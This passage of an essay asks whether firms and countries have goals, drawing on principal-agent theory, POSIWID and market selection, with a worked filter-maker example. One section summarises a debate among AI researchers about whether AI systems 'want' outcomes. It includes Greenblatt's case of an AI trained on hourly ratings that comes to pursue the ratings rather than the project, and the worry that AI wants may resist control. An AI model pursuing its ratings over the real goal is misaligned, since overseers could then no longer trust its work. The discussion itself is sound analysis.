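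Two members with the same goal can fail the test. Suppose two factory managers each choose between an old and a new standard for filter parts. Both value the result at 2 if they both choose the new standard, 1 if they both choose the old one, and 0 if their parts don't fit together. If both are using the old standard, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in charge of both factories would always choose the new standard, so the one-agent model gives the wrong prediction if they stay. The model predicts correctly if each manager assumes the other will follow. Whether two people with the same goal count as one agent therefore depends on how they reason about each other.

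### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues applied the framework to a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each citizen benefits from pollution at home, up to a point, and suffers from the world total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, given what the others do. The researchers reduced citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They then asked whether a model that treats each country as one agent, with the same form of preferences as a citizen, could predict the new pollution levels. They trained a neural network on 1,000 of these changes to turn the citizens' altered preferences into a country's, and tested the model on another 500. They compared its predictions with a baseline forecast that the change would make no difference.

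| How a country decides | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: payments make honest voting worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median: the middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator: one citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95 per cent in the first case and almost 89 per cent in the second, but increased it by about 9 per cent under a random dictator.

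The first result is nearly guaranteed, because the sum of citizens' utilities has the same mathematical form as the utility function in the simple model. A country that maximises that sum is therefore exactly the kind of agent the model assumes. The median result is more interesting because it was not guaranteed. The random-dictator result fits the intuition that a country has no lasting aim if a lottery decides whose aim it follows. But some of the error in that case comes from the lottery's randomness, which no forecast could remove, so the result is weaker evidence that agency is absent than it appears in the table.

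The setting is very artificial, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They chose the range of preferences by hand, and the simulated citizens always reach an equilibrium in which nobody would gain by changing their vote. Because each country votes on a single number and every citizen has one favourite level, neither voting cycles nor the discursive dilemma can arise. A forecast of no change is also easy to beat, and a neural network that predicted pollution directly, without treating the countries as agents, might have done as well. The simulation shows that the voting rule can affect how well we predict a country's behaviour by treating it as wanting something, and that this effect can be measured, but it doesn't show how often real organisations would pass the test.

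### Does the filter-maker want profit or safe water?

Nobody can build a complete model of a real company's members, let alone rerun its history with different prices. But an investigator can still use the requirement that predictions match to decide what to look for. One hypothesis is that the filter-maker wants profit and tests filters when testing is profitable. The other is that it wants safe water and needs enough profit to stay in business. In a good year with strict safety laws, both hypotheses predict that it tests every filter and watches its costs.

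Costly choices can distinguish a company that wants safe water from one that wants only profit. Suppose a company sells 100,000 filters a year and earns £300,000 before testing, which costs £2 per filter. Buyers can't see the tests, so assume that testing brings in no extra money. A profit-seeking company tests nothing and keeps the £300,000. A company that wants safe water tests every filter and keeps £100,000. If competition forces the price down by £1, the second company can still test every filter, but it makes no profit. If the price falls by £2, it can afford to test only half. If the price falls by £3, neither company can test anything without making a loss, and they behave the same way unless the second would rather close than sell untested filters. An investigator who studied the company only after the £3 fall would learn almost nothing about what it wanted, and would learn most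 from years in which it could have acted differently and stayed in business.

A costly choice can also be an investment. The company may expect that one poisoned customer would ruin it, or that a future regulator will reward firms with good records. A profit maximiser cares about the present value of all future payouts, so a loss today doesn't refute the hypothesis that the company wants profit. But if every sacrifice counts as an investment in some unspecified future profit, the hypothesis is nearly as empty as the constant utility function. Anyone defending it has to say roughly what the return will be and when it should arrive, preferably before anyone knows whether it did.

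Another test is to see what an organisation does when its usual way of pursuing a goal is blocked. Suppose a company sells water filters and its only test bench breaks. If it wants people to have safe water, it should pay an outside laboratory to test the filters or delay shipments, even where no law requires a test. It would be more revealing if a city made its tap water so clean that nobody there needed a filter. A company that wants profit would lose a market and may lobby against the waterworks. A company that wants safe water would have achieved its goal in that city, and should take its filters elsewhere. If a company that claims to want safe water fights the waterworks, safe water is probably not the goal that guides its decisions. This would not prove that it wants profit, since managers and staff might be defending their jobs.

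How a company spends a windfall can help show what its goal is, because the extra money eases the pressure to survive. If a rival's factory burns down and the filter-maker unexpectedly earns an extra £500,000, a profit-seeker will pay it out or invest it wherever the return is highest. A company that wants safe water might buy a second test bench or sell filters below cost in poor districts. Building a bigger factory would serve both aims, so an investigator may have to wait until the company runs out of profitable ways to expand. If the filter-maker were a non-profit, the absence of dividends would not be evidence of its goal, since the law forbids them.

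None of these observations is enough on its own to establish whether an organisation has a goal. They are useful together because an explanation invented to fit one will often fail to fit another.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

People who distrust official aims often quote the management consultant Stafford Beer's slogan that "the purpose of a system is what it does". In *What is cybernetics?*, an address at the University of Valladolid, Beer (2002) called it a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions. He also argued that there is no point in saying that a system has a purpose it constantly fails to achieve.

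The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) in 2025 and replied to its defenders in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One of his examples is Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes that its purpose is to stop Israel can predict that it will question security staff and try to intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, they have no reason to expect espionage rather than unrelated activities. We can therefore predict an organisation's behaviour very well from an aim it constantly fails to achieve, and this is what the tests in this section require of an aim.

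His other main objection is that the slogan doesn't distinguish purposes from side effects. New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide. Alexander imagines a city department that exists to emit carbon dioxide, but whose pipes people happen to use as a road for their motorcycles. Both systems transport people and emit carbon dioxide, but if each were offered a clean technology at no extra cost, the bus system would presumably accept it and the carbon dioxide department would refuse.

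*A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or* (Jose, 2022) quotes Beer's fuller wording, that a good observer infers a system's purpose "from its actions and thus from the resultant state". What an organisation tries, and what it tries next when that fails, is good evidence of its aim. The resulting state is weaker evidence than Beer's "thus" implies, because it also depends on opponents, luck and the difficulty of the task. At Kerr's insurer, the resulting state was a side effect of avoiding complaints.

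Most of the slogan's defenders mean something more moderate. On the most popular reading, if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider that it may be succeeding at a different one. Alexander accepts that, but thinks the slogan treats one possible explanation as the only one. Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, defends the slogan for some cases. In a comment that Alexander reprints, Reddy says it would be absurd to call rapid innovation the purpose of a civil service whose incentives reward caution. Alexander answers that innovation is still the goal, and perverse incentives prevent it. Much of this disagreement disappears if we say that innovation is the official aim and caution the operative one. The remaining, empirical question is whether the civil service would change its incentives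 if its leaders saw clearly what those incentives produced.

Alexander also asks which system people mean. A government whose many policies push up house prices may contain a bureau that makes houses slightly cheaper. It would be false to say that the bureau's purpose is expensive housing, even if that were true of the government as a whole. He also rejects judging a system by its behaviour alone, because investigators can use lobbying records and stated reasons to rule out explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. They could use the filter-maker's minutes in the same way. If the directors discussed the waterworks only as a threat to sales, that is evidence about what guides their decisions, although an investigator should check it against what the company did next.

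### Ranking organisations by coherence

All this assumes that the organisation has a fairly consistent aim. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tried to measure how consistent various entities seem. He recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Together, four of them listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters ranked the entities by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, which included how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entities by both qualities.

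In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, organisations that were rated more intelligent were also rated less coherent. The same was true of living creatures and of the AI models of the time. This is at most weak evidence that it makes less sense to attribute particular goals to a company as it becomes more intelligent, because the raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. At least one rater placed every organisation above every individual in intelligence, for want of a better way to compare them. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment, and suggests that intelligent entities may merely seem incoherent because people understand fewer of their actions.

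The question about coherence also covered a fixed utility function, a self-consistent set of goals, and the absence of self-undermining behaviour, which are separate properties. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work, agrees that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. Such a company could have many more aims than before and pursue each competently. Even a truly incoherent organisation can be effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly capability multiplied by the share of it that the entity applies coherently. On that formula, a firm that triples its capability while its coherent share falls from 80 to 50 per cent becomes nearly twice as effective.

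The later work uses measurements instead of opinions, but it measures AI models, not organisations. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's errors into bias, which pushes every attempt in the same direction, and variance, which scatters them. They report that variance accounts for more of the errors as tasks get harder and models reason for longer. One objection in the critique is that a rock is extremely coherent by this measure, while a model with very little error could count as very incoherent if that error were scattered. Responding to the original survey, Jakub had already argued in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence.

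Still, it would be useful to separate scattered errors from consistent ones in an organisation. An investigator could give the same doubtful claim to twenty clerks at Kerr's insurer. If some paid too much and others too little, confusion would be the most likely explanation. If nearly all of them paid too much, something would be pushing their decisions in one direction. The investigator could then change what the firm counted as an error and see whether the payments changed too.

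## Must the parts of a firm share its goal?

If nearly all of the insurer's clerks overpaid the same claim, they would produce a common result that none of them had chosen. Each clerk would probably just want a pay rise and an easy day. Most firms depend on people with personal aims like these. The filter-maker might spend ten years bringing safe water to a whole region with a workforce that mostly wants wages, promotion or a manager's approval. Few of those workers may expect to still be there when the project ends.

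### Dividing up a long project

Suppose the plan requires a second factory in year six. The directors divide that goal into smaller ones, and managers divide those again, until a site engineer has to get a drain approved by Friday. She can do this well without caring whether the factory opens. Her budget keeps her from spending the company's money on most other things. Her manager uses performance measures to check whether the drain is on schedule, and looks in person at what the measures miss. If she resigns, her successor takes over the same task and deadline.

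This works only while somebody compares the results with the long-term goal and revises the smaller goals. If the river floods the site in year three, a drain finished on time is useless, and someone has to notice and assign new tasks. A workforce that kept to its original tasks whatever happened would fail the test of Jørgensen and colleagues, because its members would be following fixed rules. But a few people can do the revising, and even they may do it mainly for their salaries.

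### A coalition that never settles its conflicts

Dividing up a plan is harder if the people at the top disagree about it. Cyert and March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), thought that people at the top usually do disagree, and that bargaining within the coalition leaves many conflicts unresolved. In their account, each department works on its own part of the problem, and the firm sets an acceptable level for each goal instead of looking for the best overall combination. The firm also deals with conflicting goals one at a time. If the factory wants steady production and the sales staff want to satisfy every customer, the firm does first one and then the other, so nobody has to decide which matters more.

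For example, late deliveries might rise in March, so the filter-maker's managers shorten the tests. In September customers return more filters, so the managers lengthen the tests again. No one weighs punctuality against safety either time, but the company may still keep both within limits for years. Similarly, a house with separate controls for heat and humidity can stay comfortable although neither control measures comfort.

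By the behavioural standard, this firm wants several things to a moderate degree. But it attends to a goal only when someone notices a shortfall. If nobody measures contamination in customers' kitchens, the firm may never work on water safety, even if every member of the coalition would put it first when asked. Cyert and March also held that firms adjust their targets in the light of past performance, so a company that has lived with a certain failure rate for years may come to regard it as normal. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting*, an assessment of the book's influence, connects it with later research on organisational learning and evolutionary economics.

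### A set of contracts

Unlike Cyert and March, who think a firm has goals, however untidy, Jensen and Meckling (1976) argue in *Theory of the Firm* that it has none. They describe most organisations as legal fictions that serve as a "nexus" for contracts among individuals. They consider it misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be, because its behaviour, like a market's, results from many people pursuing conflicting objectives. We seldom think of the wheat market as a person with intentions, and they think it is a mistake to see a firm that way. They also see little point in distinguishing the inside of a firm from the outside, since the filter-maker has contracts with its testers just as it does with its carbon supplier and the customers who can demand a refund.

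Their theory explains how people with different objectives can still serve an owner. In an agency relationship, a principal engages an agent to do something and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of three things:

- Monitoring: what the principal spends on watching and controlling the agent, including through budgets, pay policies and operating rules.
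- Bonding: what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour.
- Residual loss: what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would be best for her.

Suppose the filter-maker's owner spends £20,000 a year on inspections, and her production manager spends £3,000 on an outside auditor to vouch for his records. His decisions still cost her £12,000, so the agency costs are £35,000. If another £10,000 of inspections would save only £4,000 of that loss, she should not buy them. A sensibly run firm therefore contains people who sometimes act against its purpose, because preventing this would cost too much. Jensen and Meckling note that agency costs arise at every level, so the production manager has the same problem with his own staff. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), the idea that motivated Jensen was that people pursue their own objectives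 and organisations have to keep down the cost of the resulting conflicts.

Even if all this is true, firms may still have aims. The citizens simulated by Jørgensen and colleagues also pursued their own interests, yet two of the three voting rules made their countries predictable as single agents. Whether a firm has aims depends on which contracts its people have. After a drought, the wheat market settles at whatever price balances supply and demand, and nobody has the job of restoring the old price. The filter-maker's contracts, by contrast, can require whoever runs purchasing to find safe carbon when a supplier fails. The economist David Gindis objects more generally that this theory either denies that firms exist or treats them as nothing but the sum of their parts.

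### Paying testers for every filter shipped

The filter-maker can count the filters that each tester passes for shipping, but cannot see how carefully she tested them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs like this, in which a worker has several tasks and some are hard to measure. In such jobs, pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

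Suppose one filter in twenty is contaminated. A careful test takes eight minutes and catches every bad filter, while a quick test takes four minutes and catches a third of them. The company pays the tester £2 for every filter shipped, and earns £3 on each before paying her. In an eight-hour shift, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Careful tests | Quick tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filters tested | 60 | 120 |
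| Filters shipped | 57 | 118 |
| Bad filters shipped | 0 | 4 |
| Tester's pay | £114 | £236 |
| Company's profit | £57 | £118 |

The tester more than doubles her pay by testing badly, and she loses £2 for every bad filter she catches. The company also makes £61 more profit, but four bad filters end up in customers' kitchens. A company that would give up more than about £15 to prevent each of those should prefer careful tests.

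In a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the tester puts effort t₁ into getting filters out and t₂ into checking them. The company observes t₁ with some random error and pays a fixed amount β plus a rate α for each unit of observed output. The value of the job to her is

αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

where C is the cost to her of her total effort, r is her aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the error. Both kinds of effort are equally tiring, but only t₁ raises her pay. If α is even slightly above zero, she does best by setting t₂ to zero. If α is zero, she has no financial reason to prefer either task.

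A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the company has a good measure of output. This depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some work without extra pay. Otherwise, a tester on a fixed wage might do nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that their theory helps explain why many employees have little or no performance pay. For example, a newspaper may pay freelance writers by the word but give its staff reporters a fixed wage. Such cases fit the theory but could have other explanations.

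The company has other remedies. It could pay packers by the unit and give testers a fixed wage, since in the model it is better to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. It could also install a bench that holds every filter for eight minutes, because constraints can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. Or it could slip known bad filters into each batch and count how many the tester catches. But people can game a measure like that. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who may try to hit one when a different play would be better. A tester might learn to recognise the planted filters and ignore the others.

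These remedies can work even if the tester does not care about safe water, because they only have to stop her other wants from leading her to act against it.

### The dispute about corporations and wanting

The same question came up in the comments on Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system may be good at working out which action would best achieve an outcome without wanting that outcome, and might help just as well with a different one. He noted that language models already suggest ways around obstacles when prompted. If that counts as wanting, the user can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. But arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control or test what it wants. Christiano thought Soares was switching between a weak sense of wanting and the stronger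 sense on which those arguments rely.

Soares had argued in an earlier comment that the world is too unpredictable to plan completely in advance, so something has to keep reasoning as surprises arrive. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, answered that one could ask for a good next action each time. He imagined training an AI for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work. The AI might learn to want a good rating for the hour rather than the success of the project. More generally, he thought a system could achieve long-run goals even if none of its core components wanted them, and that this was common in corporations.

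Another participant doubted that Greenblatt could find a clear example. This participant described corporations as mostly trees of supervisors, in which employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses, and said the incentives create many shared wants, along with some resistance. Greenblatt agreed that the wants exist, but questioned whether they had to be long-term. He added that how long-term they are matters a great deal for danger.

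The site engineer and the tester support Greenblatt. But Jensen and Meckling, like Holmstrom and Milgrom, assume a principal who already has an objective and designs contracts to serve it. They show that most of the people in a firm can be short-sighted, but not that everyone can be. Share ownership may close some of that gap. Jensen and Meckling define a corporation partly by claims on its future cash that owners can generally sell without anyone's permission. An investor who plans to sell next year still gains from a factory that will pay off in ten years, as long as buyers expect it to. A series of short-term owners can then support a long-term project, though this works badly when buyers cannot see the benefits.

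As the reply about bosses says, much of what employees want at work comes from above, but goals are passed down less reliably than that reply implies. Some of the goal is lost at each level, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests that the unmeasured part is the most likely to be lost. At Kerr's insurer, managers wanted accurate payments, but the clerks ended up trying to avoid complaints. And if Cyert and March are right, the people at the top of a firm often have no single goal to pass down.

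Christiano's objection has the awkward implication that whoever controls a company's instructions can change its aim without much resistance. A purchasing manager who buys safe carbon to please his boss will buy doubtful carbon when his boss wants that instead. He is competent and easy to redirect, and so is a company full of people like him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who partly sided with Soares, would say that such a system still wants things, and that whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question. He seems right about the word "wants", but for a company with a founding purpose the separate question is the important one. Staff who want safe water themselves may be no better at their jobs, but they are harder to redirect when a new manager or a cheaper rival gives the company a reason to stop testing.

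### Trying things and keeping what works

A commenter on *"Aligned" foundation models don't imply aligned systems*, a post arguing that alignment belongs to whole systems and not to a model on its own, thought instructions matter less than people suppose. In the commenter's view, a large company gets most of its direction from many people trying things, then doing more of what worked and less of what didn't, more than from a written plan or the one in the chief executive's head.

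The commenter imagined a gym chain that earns half its revenue from members who no longer come. The chief executive sets a target for the time staff spend on customer calls, so employees add a phone menu and keep testing new versions. Another target covers the share of members who cancel each month. If a new menu makes cancelling easier, the cancellation rate rises and somebody reverses the change. Eventually the chain has a phone menu so confusing that it keeps people from leaving, although nobody decided to build one.

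The post's author replied that companies often build such traps on purpose, and that a company whose managers knew what they were aiming for would do at least as well and could skip many of the trials. The commenter had worked at a start-up where one founder deliberately copied other companies' tricks. Some worked, but most drove customers away and brought in little money. The two eventually agreed on much, including that explicit reasoning helps if people do it well, but they still disagreed about how often people do it well.

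An imaginary gym and one person's memory of a start-up are weak evidence about companies in general, and the chief executive in the example chose both targets. But he didn't have to want the maze, or even foresee it, so the example shows how a company could acquire an aim that none of its members had.

The same could happen at the filter-maker. A shift supervisor shortens the test to seven minutes and watches the number of returned filters. The number doesn't change, because customers can't taste the contamination, so the shorter test stays. The next year someone tries six minutes. Nobody proposes to stop testing properly, and each person involved may sincerely want people to have safe water and believe that the returns would have revealed a problem.

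### When the parts predict the whole

An investigator who interviewed every tester still could not work out how many bad filters the company ships, because the same tester might ship none on a fixed wage and four a day on piece rates. The investigator would also need to know what the company measures and rewards, who sees which results, and who can change the instructions. She should then be able to predict what the company will do from its people, as Ludwig would expect. Knowing what the people want is enough only in special cases, such as a firm whose owner makes all the decisions herself and can check that others carry them out. Even shared goals may not be enough, as in the example of two factory managers who both preferred the new standard but stayed with the old one.

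In other cases, the investigator can almost ignore what individuals want. If the deadline, budget and manager would get the drain approved no matter who had the engineer's job, knowing her private ambitions does little to help predict the outcome. Such ambitions matter more where procedures leave people free to choose, which tends to happen where the company cannot measure the work.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, filter testers on a fixed wage have no financial reason to prefer careful tests or quick ones, so even a slight personal preference can decide how carefully they work. A tester whose own family uses the filters might spend eight minutes on each one for years. Her colleague might spend four, test the same sixty filters and read all afternoon. The company's records would show that she rejects about three filters a day and her colleague about one, but that difference could also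 arise because they received different batches.

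## Does competition eliminate firms that do not maximise profit?

The filter-maker pays for tests that its rivals skip, so it has less than they do to invest and to fall back on in a bad year. According to the market selection argument, competition eventually removes such firms, so economists can treat the ones that remain as profit maximisers, whatever their managers believe they are doing. A profit maximiser here is a firm that always chooses what gives its owners the highest expected present value of payouts, where a pound paid later counts for less than a pound paid now.

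### From positive profit to maximum profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by car, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where there will still be traffic after the other cars run out of petrol, even though none of the drivers planned their route. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, without any driver having changed route.

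Alchian thought competitive selection could explain much economic behaviour. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already happened to use fewer workers per machine have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive. The average firm therefore comes to use less labour, much as if managers had worked out the right response.

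On this account, a firm needs a realised profit above zero to survive. Alchian complained that people confuse this with maximum profit, a much stronger requirement. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. It may also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has survived a century of competition may owe its age to the same kind of luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many similar companies started out.

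Milton Friedman reached a stronger conclusion in 1953. He argued that a business whose behaviour happens to be consistent with rationally maximising returns "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while any other business tends to lose resources and needs money from outside to survive. He concluded that economists could assume that firms act as if they maximised their expected returns. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, quote an objection from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. He wrote that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should assume selection itself, not the maximisation that it produces only in certain circumstances.

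A firm that earns £1 when it could have earned £100 passes Alchian's test but fails Friedman's. Stephen Enke suggested in 1951 that competition might remove the difference between the two tests. If firms compete actively for long enough, he thought, only those whose choices are close to the best possible will earn even the normal profit they need to stay open.

Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, builds a model in which Enke is right. In each period one new firm enters the industry, with its costs, demand and fixed output all drawn at random, and takes some customers from the existing firms. A firm leaves when its accumulated profits fall below zero. Luo proves that if every firm is tiny compared with the market and entry is cheap, after enough time the survivors will almost certainly be firms that happen to have the best technology, the most favourable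 demand and very nearly the output that maximises their profit.

In nearly the worst case for the filter-maker, companies without test benches keep entering until the price only just covers their own costs. The filter-maker then loses £2 on each filter, the amount it spends on testing. If it sells 100,000 filters a year, its £500,000 in capital would run out in two and a half years.

Luo's model relies on three assumptions: nobody takes money out of a firm, established firms never have bad luck, and no firm is big enough to deliberately harm another.

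### Growth from retained earnings

Even if the filter-maker covers its costs, it could become insignificant because its rivals grow faster. Sidney Winter developed this version of the argument in papers from 1964 and 1971, and in a 1982 book with Richard Nelson. Firms expand by reinvesting their profits. Profit maximisers have the most to reinvest, so they come to dominate the industry.

A firm's capital grows at a rate that depends on how much it earns and how much of that it keeps:

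growth rate = return on capital × share of earnings retained

Suppose the filter-maker earns 8 per cent a year on its capital and reinvests all of it, while a rival that skips the tests earns 10 per cent. Each starts with £1 million.

| Company | Return | Share retained | Growth | Capital after 36 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter-maker | 8% | 100% | 8% | £16.0 million |
| Rival that pays out 40% | 10% | 60% | 6% | £8.1 million |
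| Rival that pays out nothing | 10% | 100% | 10% | £30.9 million |

If the rival pays out 40 per cent of its earnings, the filter-maker ends up about twice as large, despite its tests. If the rival also retains everything, the filter-maker holds about a third of their joint capital after 36 years, and its share keeps falling. The two would grow equally fast if the rival paid out 20 per cent.

The rival that pays out 40 per cent has not necessarily made a mistake, because its owners may prefer to have the money sooner. Over the 36 years they receive about £4.8 million, while the filter-maker's owners receive nothing.

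### Patience and profitability

Blume and Easley show how the owners' patience affects survival when prices can change. In their first model, each owner has one firm and cannot borrow or invest in other firms. Every year he decides how much of the firm's revenue to spend on himself, and he reinvests the rest. His patience is measured by his discount factor, β, which is the weight he gives to satisfaction next year compared with satisfaction now. The firm's marginal return, R, is what one more pound invested in it brings back a year later.

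A firm's survival depends on β × R. To compare two firms, we divide the first firm's β × R by the second's for each year and multiply these yearly ratios together. If the product shrinks towards zero over time, so does the first firm's share of all the capital in the economy.

In Blume and Easley's examples, each owner reinvests a fixed fraction β of revenue. Suppose the filter-maker's owner has a β of 0.98 and gets back £1.08 for each pound invested, while her rival has a β of 0.95 and gets back £1.10. Her capital grows by about 5.8 per cent a year (0.98 × 1.08 ≈ 1.058) and his by 4.5 per cent (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). As long as those returns last, the more profitable firm grows more slowly. If he were as patient as she is, his capital would grow by 7.8 per cent a year and her share would shrink.

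The selection argument does hold in this model under three conditions. The owners must be equally patient. The firm that does not maximise profit must not have increasing returns, where each extra pound invested brings in more than the last. The maximising firm must never do worse than the other firm with the same investment, and must keep doing better by at least some fixed proportion. The other firm's share then falls towards zero. Its owner runs it down by choice, not because creditors force it to close, since reinvesting pays him too little.

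The only producer of a product can escape this. As the firm shrinks, its product becomes scarce, the price rises without limit, and reinvesting becomes worthwhile again. This would protect the filter-maker if buyers regarded tested filters as a separate product. But buyers cannot tell a tested filter from an untested one, so a shortage of tested filters does not raise the price.

Even if owners are equally patient, the most efficient firms may not survive. Blume and Easley simulate an economy where four firms turn the same material into two goods that people use together. Two are specialists that each make almost only one good, and two are generalists that make a mixture. The specialists are more efficient together. For example, one generalist makes 0.3 units of the first good and 0.7 of the second from a unit of material, but if the specialists shared that unit, they could make 0.3 and 0.76.

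The specialists are vulnerable because their revenue swings. When one expands too far, the price of its product collapses and it loses capital, which leads to a shortage and high profits the following year. These swings erode capital because growth compounds. A firm whose capital rises by half one year and falls by half the next loses a quarter of it every two years, although its average growth rate is zero. The generalists earn something from both goods, so a collapse in one price hurts them less. If consumers insist strongly enough on using the goods together, both specialists disappear and both generalists remain. A newcomer with the first specialist's technology then fails even if it starts with a third of all the capital. The specialists could have prevented this by merging and balancing their output, but competition did not make them coordinate.

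In the simulation, every firm maximises profit with the technology it has. Blume and Easley point out that the result would be the same if the two generalists did not maximise profit at all, so efficient maximisers would still fail to drive them out.

### Money from investors

Blume and Easley find that a capital market, in which investors can move their money from poor firms to good ones, makes Friedman's argument hold only in a trivial way. If all investors forecast correctly, nobody ever puts money into a firm that does not maximise profit, so such firms never open and competition has none to eliminate.

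If investors disagree about which firms are profitable, some firms that do not maximise profit will get funding, and they will last as long as the investors who believe in them stay rich enough. Whether competition eliminates these firms therefore depends on whether mistaken investors lose their wealth. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a careless investor always puts 87.5 per cent of his savings into a good technology and the rest into a bad one, which produces a fifth less than another available technology. A sensible investor avoids the bad technology and expects the prices that would prevail if everyone forecast correctly. But the careless investor's presence in the market prevents those prices, so the sensible investor divides his money between the good technologies in the wrong proportions.

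The sensible investor ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than about 99.94 per cent of it. Otherwise, his share typically keeps fluctuating between 38 and 71 per cent, and the bad technology stays in use. This proves that mistaken investors can keep an inefficient firm in business indefinitely. It does not show how often they do, because Blume and Easley chose the sensible investor's rule themselves, and other rules of the same type would eventually give him all the wealth. In their examples, he would also end up with all of it if he could foresee the effects of other people's mistakes, but they think that is too much to assume about anybody.

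The filter-maker could therefore survive on money from people who overestimate its profits. It might also attract people who know it earns less but invest because they want safe water. Blume and Easley don't consider such investors, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If they accept 8 per cent when others earn 10, their wealth will grow more slowly than other investors' unless they spend a smaller share of it.

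### Why a profit maximiser eventually fails

In the examples so far, a profit maximiser could lose ground to more patient or better balanced firms. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) prove that a profit maximiser in their model is certain to go bankrupt, while some firms that do not maximise profit have a chance of lasting for ever.

In Dutta and Radner's model, the firm starts with some capital, and its earnings vary randomly over time but are positive on average. The owner can withdraw money at any time, and the firm fails if its capital falls to zero. Leaving a pound in the firm helps protect it against a run of losses, but the owner has to wait for the money. This protection is worth a great deal when capital is low, but its value shrinks to very little as capital grows. At some level of capital, which they call b*, another pound is worth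 as much inside the firm as outside it. A profit maximiser pays out nothing while capital is below b* and pays out any excess above it.

Under this policy, the firm's capital never rises above b*. Each time capital reaches b*, there is some chance that losses will wipe out the firm before capital returns to that level. If that chance were one in a hundred, the firm would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred such cycles, and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five hundred.

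A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can do better, because its reserves have no ceiling. If it pays out a constant amount each year, the probability that it is ever ruined is

exp(−2my/v)

where m is its average yearly earnings minus its payouts, y is its starting capital and v is the variance of its yearly earnings. If m is zero or negative, ruin is certain.

Suppose the filter-maker earns an average of £100,000 a year after paying for its tests, with a standard deviation of £200,000. It then makes a loss in roughly three years out of ten, and the variance, v, is 40 billion.

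| Paid out each year | Starting capital | Probability of eventual ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £500,000 | 8% |
| £60,000 | £500,000 | 37% |
| £60,000 | £1 million | 14% |
| £60,000 | £2 million | 2% |
| £100,000 | Any amount | 100% |

Dutta and Radner's result depends on defining profit as payouts to investors. Nelson and Winter meant earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that competition would have to select firms that maximise earnings in a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's theory. They reject the earnings definition because a firm that maximised its earnings would never pay its investors anything. So a firm that hoards cash may count as a profit maximiser under Nelson and Winter's definition, but not under Dutta and Radner's.

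Dutta and Radner argue that a firm that holds back money its owners could have had can still attract finance, because investors only require the return they could get elsewhere. If future payouts are discounted at 5 per cent a year, the filter-maker with £500,000 in capital could give investors payouts worth about £1.64 million today by maximising profit. A steady £60,000 a year would be worth about £910,000, allowing for the risk of ruin. If other firms offer £1.50 in present value for each pound invested, investors will want £750,000, and either policy would give them more than that. Only a firm whose best possible return just matches the market's has to maximise profit to get funding. According to Dutta and Radner, better firms will usually have some slack, because the best opportunities are scarce. The slack would disappear if anyone could copy the most productive firm immediately and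 in unlimited numbers, which is close to what happens in Luo's model.

Dutta and Radner then let new firms arrive in every period. The number of profit maximisers levels off as failures balance arrivals, while the firms that never fail keep accumulating. Eventually almost no existing firms are profit maximisers.

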